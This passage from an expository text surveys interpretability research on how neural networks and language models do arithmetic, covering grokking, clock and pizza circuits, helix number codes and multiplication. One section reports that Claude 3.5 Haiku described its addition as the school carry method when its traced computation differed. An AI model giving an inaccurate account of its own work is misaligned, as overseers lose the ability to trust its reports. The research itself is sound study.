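For most of that run, a test on the training questions would have suggested that the network had mastered division, while a test on the others would have suggested that it had only memorised half the table. The delay before it can answer the other questions depends on the amount of training data. On another task, when the training set was 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one more per cent of the data made the typical delay 40 to 50 per cent longer.

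Some networks only memorised the answers they were trained on. Power and colleagues could not get a network to answer unseen questions about the rule x³ + xy² + y, modulo 97, even when they trained it on 95 per cent of the table.

### From numbers to angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network does once it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,830 sums modulo 113, 30 per cent of the total. After about 10,000 passes through these sums, it answered nearly all of the remaining 8,939 correctly.

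The procedure they found is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, with 10 + 5 as the sum.

The network first converts each number to an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is 300° and 5 is 150°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine.

Next, the network adds the angles A and B with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

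For 300° and 150°, the first line gives 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0. The second gives (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or three o'clock. The wrap-around needs no extra step, because 450° and 90° are the same direction.

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between this direction and the candidate's, and picks the one with the highest score. Three o'clock scores 1, two and four o'clock score 0.87, and nine o'clock scores −1.

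With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied therefore uses five circles at once. On each of them, counting from 0 to 113 goes round a different number of times, called the frequency *k*. The score for a candidate *c* is approximately

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

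where αₖ is the weight that the network gives to each circle. A wrong answer may do well on one circle, but it does not do well on all five. The following scores are for 100 + 20, assuming equal weights:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
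| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

On the first circle, 15 scores almost as high as 7, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, one short of a full turn. The second circle puts 15 nearly opposite 7. The strongest wrong answers, 23 and 104, are each 16 away from 7 and score only about half as high.

The first step of this procedure is a lookup table. The network's weights hold a separate entry for each of the 113 numbers, so the network looks up the angle for 100 instead of calculating it, just as a pupil doing long multiplication uses a table of single-digit products. Each entry is used in 225 different addition problems, but the table has no entries for the problems themselves.

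### Removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. This was only a correlation, so they also intervened on the network and measured the effect on its loss, a penalty that approaches zero as the network assigns more probability to the right answer. The trained network's loss was 0.00000024, whereas assigning equal probability to 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

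Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When the researchers removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been mostly noise. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle stage with values from simple trigonometric formulas. This raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not change accuracy.

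The network therefore passes a test that Anna's table would fail. Each frequency contributes to the score of every sum, so damaging one frequency affects all the sums.

Four more networks, which differed only in their random seeds, used the same kind of procedure with three or four frequencies each. One used 40, 44 and 53, none of which the first network used. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how frequencies are selected in a simpler network that adds modulo 23. Each unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete during training. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned with the unit's output weights comes to dominate. A single unit gives a noisy answer, but the noise cancels out across 512 units, as in a majority vote.

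Researchers often find circles like these. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies of modular addition that found them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that received the numbers as pictures.

Multiplication seemed to be an exception for several years, because researchers looking for a few clean frequencies found all of them at once. But Power and colleagues had already explained that multiplication can be done by adding exponents, so it should not be an exception. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3, and the first six powers are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 5 by 6, one can add their exponents, 5 and 3, to get 8. The powers repeat after six, so the eighth power equals the second, which is 2. This is correct, since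 30 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer multiplies this way, with the exponents arranged in circles instead of the numbers themselves. Its procedure had seemed complicated only because researchers were describing it in terms of the numbers rather than their exponents. What looks like an unstructured store of answers in another network could also be a procedure that nobody has yet found the right terms to describe.

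### The table, the network and the program

An answer modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so a list of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. About half of that is enough, because a + b = b + a. The Python expression `(a+b)%113` takes 72 bits.

The network is much larger than either. It has about 227,000 parameters, based on the dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give. At 32 bits each, these take up 7.3 million bits, more than 80 times the size of the complete table. An argument from size, like those about chess or Block's machine, therefore can't show that this network doesn't store its answers. It had room for all of them, and early in training it memorised the ones it saw.

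The trained network's procedure can be described briefly with a formula, five frequencies and five weights, but the file that stores the network does not compress the table. Someone could make the file much smaller by rounding the parameters heavily or keeping only the parts that handle the five frequencies, but they would first have to know or discover that the rest was unnecessary.

### Why the procedure displaces the list

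A network that already answers every training question correctly seems to have no reason to change. But it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, and most of these experiments also use weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero throughout training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training reduces as

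total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. Larger weights make the network more confident, which lowers the first term but raises the second. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Their explanation of grokking is that a list of answers is quick to learn but inefficient, while a general procedure is slow to learn but efficient. Training builds the list first and then gradually moves weight from it to the procedure.

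Nanda and colleagues could watch this happen because they knew which five frequencies the finished network would use. They took copies of the network throughout training and tested each one without those frequencies and with only those frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers and made no use of the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its accuracy hardly changed, but its answers to the training questions depended increasingly on them. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and performance on unseen sums rose sharply. This improvement came late because the remaining memorised answers had been outweighing a procedure the network had already learned. Halfway through, "lookup table" and "algorithm" would each have described part of the network.

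Varma and colleagues tested their explanation by comparing how memorising and the trigonometric procedure are affected by a larger training set. A memorised list needs a new entry for each added pair, but a procedure already covers it. To study memorising alone, they trained networks on sums with random answers. The more pairs these networks had to memorise, the larger the weights they needed for the same confidence. In networks that used the trigonometric procedure, the size of the weights needed did not depend on the number of pairs.

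So for a small enough training set, the list should be more efficient than the procedure, as it was for a 5 × 5 multiplication table. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network could therefore lose a procedure it had already learned. They trained networks on the complete table until they answered everything correctly, then continued training them on a small part of it. Although the smaller set contradicted nothing the networks had learned, below a certain size they went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. This threshold was the same whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts. Near the threshold, the list and the procedure should be about equally efficient. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six networks settled at a middling accuracy on unseen sums, including one that got 83 per cent right.

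Nanda and colleagues' results with other moduli support the same conclusion. With modulus 53, where the full table has only 2,809 entries, their networks only memorised until the researchers made the weight decay five times stronger. With modulus 401, where 30 per cent of the table is about 48,000 pairs, the networks generalised immediately.

The sum of squared weights is an unusual measure of a network's complexity, and it differs from description length. Halving every weight cuts the sum by three-quarters but leaves the same number of weights to record in the file. When Nanda and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which favours a few large weights over many small ones, no network grokked. They suspect that the trigonometric procedure has to be spread over many units, which such a penalty discourages.

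Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2024 study by DeMoss and colleagues that comes closer to measuring description length. It found that estimates of a network's complexity typically fall when the network groks, even though it can then answer more questions. One can make such an estimate by rounding the weights as coarsely as the network's performance allows and then compressing them. The size of the compressed file is an estimate of how much information the network holds.

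Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the division network that Power and colleagues used as their main example generalised without it, after a million steps. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradual training may also favour efficient solutions, though more weakly than weight decay does. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) studies the delay by testing network designs whose built-in geometry suits the task and could let them skip the memorising phase.

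### Clock and pizza

In the procedure that Nanda and colleagues described, the network has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which its attention heads can do. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and gave some of them a fixed form of attention that cannot multiply. The networks with fixed attention also got every sum right. The researchers called the original procedure the clock and the one they found in these networks the pizza.

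A pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle, instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 5 on an ordinary clock, this midpoint lies in the direction of half past seven, or 225°. Doubling the angle gives 450°, which is three o'clock. For 1 and 2, the midpoint lies towards half past one, or 45°, and doubling that also gives three o'clock. Half past one and half past seven are at opposite ends of a line through the centre, and the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on this line. Every answer has its own line, and the region nearest to each line forms two opposite slices of the circle, which is where the name "pizza" comes from.

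It can also approximately double an angle without multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t and the network's simple units easily produce absolute values.

The method has a weak spot. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is near the rim, but the midpoint of 10 and 5 is only a quarter of the way out, and the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre itself, which is on every line. The scores on one circle differ accordingly, with w as the angle for one step:

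clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. A pizza network compensates for it by combining several circles, so that numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a network with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed on pairs that were particular distances apart. On each of the network's three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

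Clock and pizza networks give the same answers to all 3,481 sums modulo 59, but a pizza network's confidence is lower when the two numbers are far apart on its circles. Anyone who counts confidence as part of the answer can therefore tell the networks apart without looking inside them.

Zhong and colleagues could switch networks from one procedure to the other by varying how much attention the design allowed, and some networks seemed to use both at once. Many used neither, and only 34 per cent of the trained single-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left to analyse later.

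Two papers from 2025 argue that the differences are smaller than they look. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, interpret all these networks as using versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, an ancient result that identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 doesn't split into smaller factors the way 91 splits into 7 and 13, but each frequency can still narrow the answer down to a group of candidates, and the right answer is in every group.

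This predicts that the number of frequencies should grow very slowly with the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed that it does. By their theorem, four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer always outscores every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. Modulo a million, 12 frequencies are enough, while a full lookup table would have a trillion entries.

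In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, examining together all the units that shared a frequency. In both networks, the activity in the layer after attention formed a flat disc, with over 99 per cent of its variation in two dimensions. Averaging pairs of points on a circle produces a disc, while adding angles would produce only a ring. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, the account by Nanda and colleagues needs correcting in its middle step, where the angles combine. The two accounts agree on the circles at the start and the comparison at the end.

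Even this study found more than one geometry. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, formed a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions.

Whether clock and pizza are the same procedure depends on how closely we compare them. McCracken and colleagues liken them to two programs that search a network of roads in the same order but store their lists of places differently. Similarly, Ben could multiply seven by eight by adding seven eights or eight sevens; both are repeated addition, but the steps differ. To say that two systems work the same way, we therefore need to specify the level of detail, just as we need to specify the range of inputs when we say they give the same answers.

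### Proofs shorter than the table

The formula with five frequencies gets every sum modulo 113 right. A candidate's score depends only on its distance from the right answer, and cosines are the same in both directions, so checking 56 distances proves this for all 12,769 sums. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and no other candidate scores above 2.6.

Gross and colleagues turned this idea into a test of explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They wanted guarantees about real networks, such as that a network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact share and requires no understanding of how the network works, but the proof is as long as the lookup table. A shorter proof has to treat many inputs together, which is possible only if the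 network handles them in the same way and the person writing the proof understands how it does so.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 ways of proving the accuracy of small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers, using networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. Explanations that were more faithful to the network also gave stronger guarantees of accuracy.

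A guarantee is hard to prove mainly because an explanation leaves out part of the network. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the trigonometric formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. The other 5 per cent may be harmless noise, but a proof must allow for the worst case. Worst-case errors add up from one layer to the next, so the guarantee can become worthless even if the actual errors cancel out.

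In 2024 Yip and colleagues applied the approach to pizza networks. The stage that produces absolute values had been an obstacle because the obvious way to check it was one input at a time. They found that its units together estimate the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle. Known limits on the error of such estimates therefore cover all inputs at once, and applying them takes time proportional to the number of parameters.

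The length of a proof that their answers are correct can distinguish Anna from Ben, even though file size cannot. A proof for Anna has to check every entry in her table, because one entry can be right and the next wrong. A proof for Ben only has to check the steps he reuses. A short proof therefore suggests that a network follows a procedure, but a network without one might be a lookup table or might follow a procedure that nobody has understood.

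### An unusually tidy task

Modular addition is close to an ideal case for finding an algorithm. Its rule has no exceptions, its whole domain fits in 11 kilobytes, and mathematicians understood the theory of its circles long before anyone trained a network on it. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse a single layer.

Grokking is less striking on other tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in a slightly unusual set-up, and the effect was relatively weak. Varma and colleagues think the jump in modular addition is sharp because there are only two kinds of solution, an inefficient list and an efficient procedure, with nothing in between. Language is different because a model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and can learn each at a different speed and with different efficiency. Researchers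 have also found circular codes for numbers in large language models, but those models learned arithmetic from ordinary text, where most sums do not wrap around and nobody supplies a complete table.

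## How language models add and multiply

A language model can answer 4821 × 3097 immediately, write out the working first, or pass the problem to a calculator or a short program. If it uses a calculator, it only has to state the problem correctly, so a right answer is not evidence of how its weights handle numbers. If it writes out a long multiplication, anyone can check much of the procedure by reading it. If it answers immediately, the answer depends entirely on what training has put into the weights.

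Immediate answers become less reliable as the numbers get longer. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 got all of 100 five-digit additions right, but its accuracy at multiplication fell from 99 per cent for single digits to 43 per cent for three-digit numbers and 5 per cent for five-digit ones. Later models do better. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that most models get over 90 per cent of three-digit products right without written reasoning, but five-digit products are still too hard for the leading ones.

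Models also make errors in long additions. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and several other models on numbers of up to 100 digits, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed accurate throughout. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) points out that commercial models now often use such tools for larger calculations, so users rarely see how well the models calculate unaided.

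*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures the difficulty of a multiplication by counting the digits in the two numbers and multiplying that count by how many of the digits aren't zero, so 47 × 36 scores 16 and a product of two five-digit numbers scores up to 100. Accuracy often fell almost to zero for scores above 100. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, whether they came as text, images or sound, so most errors came from the calculation.

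Writing out the steps replaces one hard problem with several easy ones, but the model must still answer each easy one immediately. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79. It correctly wrote 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. To find out what happens inside such a step, researchers have mostly studied short sums that models answer immediately.

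### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with an algorithm or have memorised the answers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, without training them further on arithmetic. Each question had one of the four basic operations and two numbers, each small enough to be a single token, which in Llama3-8B means no higher than 1,000.

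The models were large enough to store a table of the answers, as GPT-3 was for three-digit sums, so the researchers had to look inside them. They ran Llama3-8B on questions such as 226 − 68 and replaced some of its internal activity with activity from other questions, such as 21 + 17. A few attention heads proved important because they copy the numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Most of the remaining computation happens in the MLP layers, which process each position separately. These heads and layers formed a circuit that still accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activity.

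In each of the later MLP layers, the circuit needs only about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5 per cent of the layer. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern in the numbers, and some directly raise the scores of answers that fit it. The researchers listed patterns, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer lies in a certain range". They counted a neuron as a heuristic if the questions that activated it overlapped enough with the questions that fitted one of the patterns. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation were heuristics.

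The right answer to 226 − 68 is 158. One neuron is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the 31 numbers in that range. Suppose that a second neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8 when the two numbers end in 6 and 8, and that a third raises the scores of answers between 130 and 160. Then 158 gains from all three neurons, while 148, 155 and 168 gain from only two each, so together the neurons pick out the right answer even though none of them subtracts 68 from 226.

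Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching neurons off. When they removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the questions it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other questions fell less. The model could still answer most of the affected questions because other heuristics also covered them. In a second test, the researchers took individual questions and removed neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to each one. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from other heuristics. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer from the relevant heuristics brought accuracy close to zero.

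Unlike Anna or Ben, the models lost some accuracy on a whole group of related questions. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use many memorised rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than memorised answers or a robust algorithm.

Each neuron helps with many questions, which is strong evidence against a list of answers. The case against an algorithm is weaker, because adding up scores from the same neurons every time and choosing the highest total is also a finite procedure that reuses its steps. In the network that learned modular addition, no single frequency identified the answer either, but the five frequencies together always did. The language models' heuristics together don't always identify the answer, and Llama3-8B makes mistakes even on short sums. The questions it got wrong had more heuristic neurons associated with them, on average, than the ones it got right, so a lack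 of heuristics does not explain the mistakes. However, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

The heuristics also develop differently from the procedure for modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia from different stages of training and found that the final heuristics appeared gradually. Even in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, removing them badly damaged its performance. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier list of answers.

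### Numbers on a coil

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and concluded that all three use an algorithm to add. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia 77.2 per cent.

The models represent a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its angle on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. The line and any one of the circles together make a coil, or helix. To add two numbers, a model could add their positions on each circle, as in modular addition. For 36 + 59 this gives:

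| Steps in the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, but the smaller circles help separate them, as the extra frequencies did in modular addition. The line distinguishes 95 from 195.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this code by replacing its activity for the first number with an approximation built only from the line and the four circles. At the best layer, the approximation raised the right answer's score 86 per cent as much as the model's real activity did, compared with 37 per cent for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The code worked less well for some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

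The researchers also traced the calculation through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a code for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two codes. They suspect the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the modular-addition network.

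### A small table inside a procedure

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the sum 36 + 59 through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the results in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They looked at features, which are patterns of activity that they could match to a meaning, rather than single neurons.

To add 36 and 59, the model works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit at the same time. For the size, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to "the sum is near 92". For the last digit, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "the sum ends in 5". Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. The model doesn't need to carry the 1, as a pupil would, because the estimate already rules out 85.

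The model gets the last digit from a lookup table of single-digit sums, which it has memorised, as most people have. The table has only 100 entries, but like the table in Levesque's pamphlet, it is useful for far more sums than it contains. The feature for the last digits 6 and 9, in either order, applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

The same feature is active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, so the last digit again depends on 6 + 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. One entry therefore contributes to answers about different subjects, which is the kind of common cause that Evans looked for in speakers. The model can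 also use such entries for intermediate results, as when it uses the result of 4 + 5 to work out that (4 + 5) × 3 is 27.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers did not find this school method when they traced how the model computed the sum. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to add through a separate process. Its knowledge of addition is tacit, and its explanations are unreliable evidence of how it adds.

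### Do these accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues describe neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the code those neurons read and write. The two descriptions overlap a lot. A neuron that reads the two-step circle will respond to even numbers, and one that reads the line may respond to answers between 150 and 180. Both would count as heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark were able to describe the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons using the line and waves of the same four periods. Replacing the neurons' real activity with these descriptions kept about 75 per cent of the neurons' performance. Claude's method would also fit the code, with the line giving the rough size and the small circles giving the last digit.

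Neurons that are individually crude can also carry out a precise calculation together. The units of the pizza networks did this, but someone who examined them one at a time might have called them heuristics.

Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons of a language model jointly follow one rule for every pair of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic codes as only part of a looser mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that angle addition may be one method among several, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the code for the sum had a weaker effect. They could not isolate the step in which the neurons combine the two numbers. If the neurons add angles, a single short formula should predict the model's scores for all 10,000 sums, whereas a patchwork of methods would require different formulas for different parts of the addition table. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in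 LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account as an open problem.

A language model writes an answer from left to right, so it has to compute each carry before it has written the digits to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry into the hundreds is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 before rounding and 1 after. The hundreds digit is then 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 651.

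A small error does no harm when the true amount is 1.51. But if the true amount is 1.98 and the model estimates 2.03, it will carry 2 instead of 1 and the digit will be one too high. Wen and colleagues found that errors did cluster near whole numbers. There would be no reason for a list of memorised sums, or a program that carries exact digits, to fail there. The pattern fits a procedure that covers all the sums but performs one step imprecisely.

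### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Bolton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in multiplication. They tested five small models on 16,991 products of numbers with up to four digits. Working without tools or written steps, the models got between 25 and 61 per cent right. Errors did not cluster near whole-number carries. In Qwen3.5-2B, which they examined most closely, wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1 per cent. When this model got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent by chance.

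A missing entry in a lookup table would not preserve whether a digit is odd or even. A network that reads a two-step circle more reliably than a ten-step one could produce this pattern, but Bolton and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it is not a general feature of language models.

Multiplication is harder than addition because each digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. In 47 × 86, the units column contains 7 × 6 = 42, so the pupil writes 2 and carries 4. The tens column contains 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80, and the carry makes it 84, so the pupil writes 4 and carries 8. The hundreds column contains 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, which completes the answer, 4,042. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, then

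total in column k = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The answer's digit is the last digit of this total, and the remaining digits are carried to the next position. When both numbers have four digits, the answer's fourth digit from the right depends on ten single-digit products, and its seventh depends on all sixteen.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right, but only about 1 per cent of complete answers. It soon learned the leftmost digit and the two rightmost, and later the third from the right, but never the four in between. A network with six times as many layers failed in the same way.

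The researchers trained another copy of the small network on examples that included written working, and removed a little more of the working after each pass through the data. By the end, the copy received only questions and answers, and it got all 1,000 new products right. The two networks had the same design and saw the same multiplication problems, so ordinary training had found only a partial solution even though the design allowed a complete one.

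In the successful network, attention heads in the first layer each pick out one digit from each number. A head's output is a weighted sum of the codes for the two digits, which is enough to identify their product. The network stores these results at different positions in the text, and the second layer retrieves the ones it needs for the next digit of the answer. The procedure resembles long multiplication. The digit codes resemble the ones Kantamneni and Tegmark found. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits another, so the code combines a circle of two steps with a circle of five.

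Bai and colleagues then trained another network without showing it any written working. They had it predict the total in each column, including the carry, as well as the answer. With this extra task, it got 99 per cent of products right. Like the earlier network, it picked out pairs of digits, but one of its heads attended to all the necessary digits at once.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that related digits are far apart because the numbers are written in a line. If the digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid with a cell for each pair of digits, every step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. The grid makes the task easier partly because its designer has already decided which digits belong together, whereas the transformer has to learn this.

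### A space between the digits

A much smaller change to the layout can also make a large difference. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a transformer with 4.8 million parameters on a million products of numbers from 0 to 9,999. Without spaces between the digits, it got 1 per cent of new products right. With spaces, three networks got 89, 80 and 78 per cent right. All of these networks answered without writing out their working, and a network that did write it out reached 100 per cent.

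The researchers suggest that the spaces help because they give the network somewhere to prepare each digit. Without spaces, the activity at one position has to both represent the current digit and predict the next one. The researchers have not ruled out other explanations, such as the extra computation that additional positions allow, and they ran the version without spaces only once.

The complete table of these 100 million products takes up about 330 megabytes. At 32 bits per parameter, the network is about 19 megabytes, far too small to hold the table. The million training answers take up only about 3.3 megabytes, so the network may have had room to memorise them, but memorising them would not explain its success on new products.

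Satariyan and colleagues also found that, at the space before each digit of the answer, the network's activity lies on a ring, and the angle corresponds to the carry into that digit's column. In their data the carry could be as high as 30.

To test whether the network uses this code, they replaced some of its activity while it computed one product with activity from another. They chose pairs of products that nearly always had the same column sum before the carry, but had different carries. For example, if the products in a column add up to 47, a carry of 10 makes the total 57 and the digit 7, while a carry of 5 makes the total 52 and the digit 2. Replacing the activity at the single space before the fourth digit from the right made the network answer as if the carry were 5 instead of 10 in 84 per cent of cases. For a range of other differences between carries, this digit changed by the predicted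 amount in 95 to 100 per cent of cases.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between the ring and the carry. But because the column sums matched, the patch would have given the same result if the space held the total including the carry, instead of the carry alone. For the next three columns to the left, the patch only partly worked. The researchers traced the carry for two of these columns to the space before a neighbouring digit, from which it moves to the space before its own digit. They do not yet know how the network calculates the carry.

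The remaining errors are almost always off by one, and most are in the two middle digits. A slightly wrong angle would cause such errors. Satariyan and colleagues therefore found something close to Ben's procedure, with a separate quantity for the carry, but less exact than written arithmetic. They see no contradiction with the heuristics in larger language models, whose training text never forced them to track carries systematically.

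### What arithmetic shares with recitation

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model's weights that it seems to use mostly for reciting memorised text, then measured which other abilities got worse.

Their method relies on how quickly a model's loss rises when its weights change slightly in a given direction. Disturbing a mechanism that many texts depend on raises the loss on all of them, so the average effect is large. Disturbing weights that store one passage may raise the loss sharply on that passage but barely changes it on others, so the average effect is small. The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, they kept the weight components with the largest average effects and removed the rest.

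Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it managed 3.4 per cent. Its other abilities declined by very different amounts:

| Task | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
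| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but it gave the total, 20 + 80 + 160, as 220 instead of 260.

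One explanation is that the model had memorised many of its sums. Merullo and colleagues consider this possible for a model of this size, but also suggest that arithmetic may use specialised weights for precise calculations. Most text requires no arithmetic, so even a perfect adding procedure would have little effect on the average loss, and the edit could remove that procedure along with the memorised passages. Some of the difference may also come from the tasks, since a slightly damaged model might do better on a true-or-false question, which has only one wrong answer, than on a sum, which has many.

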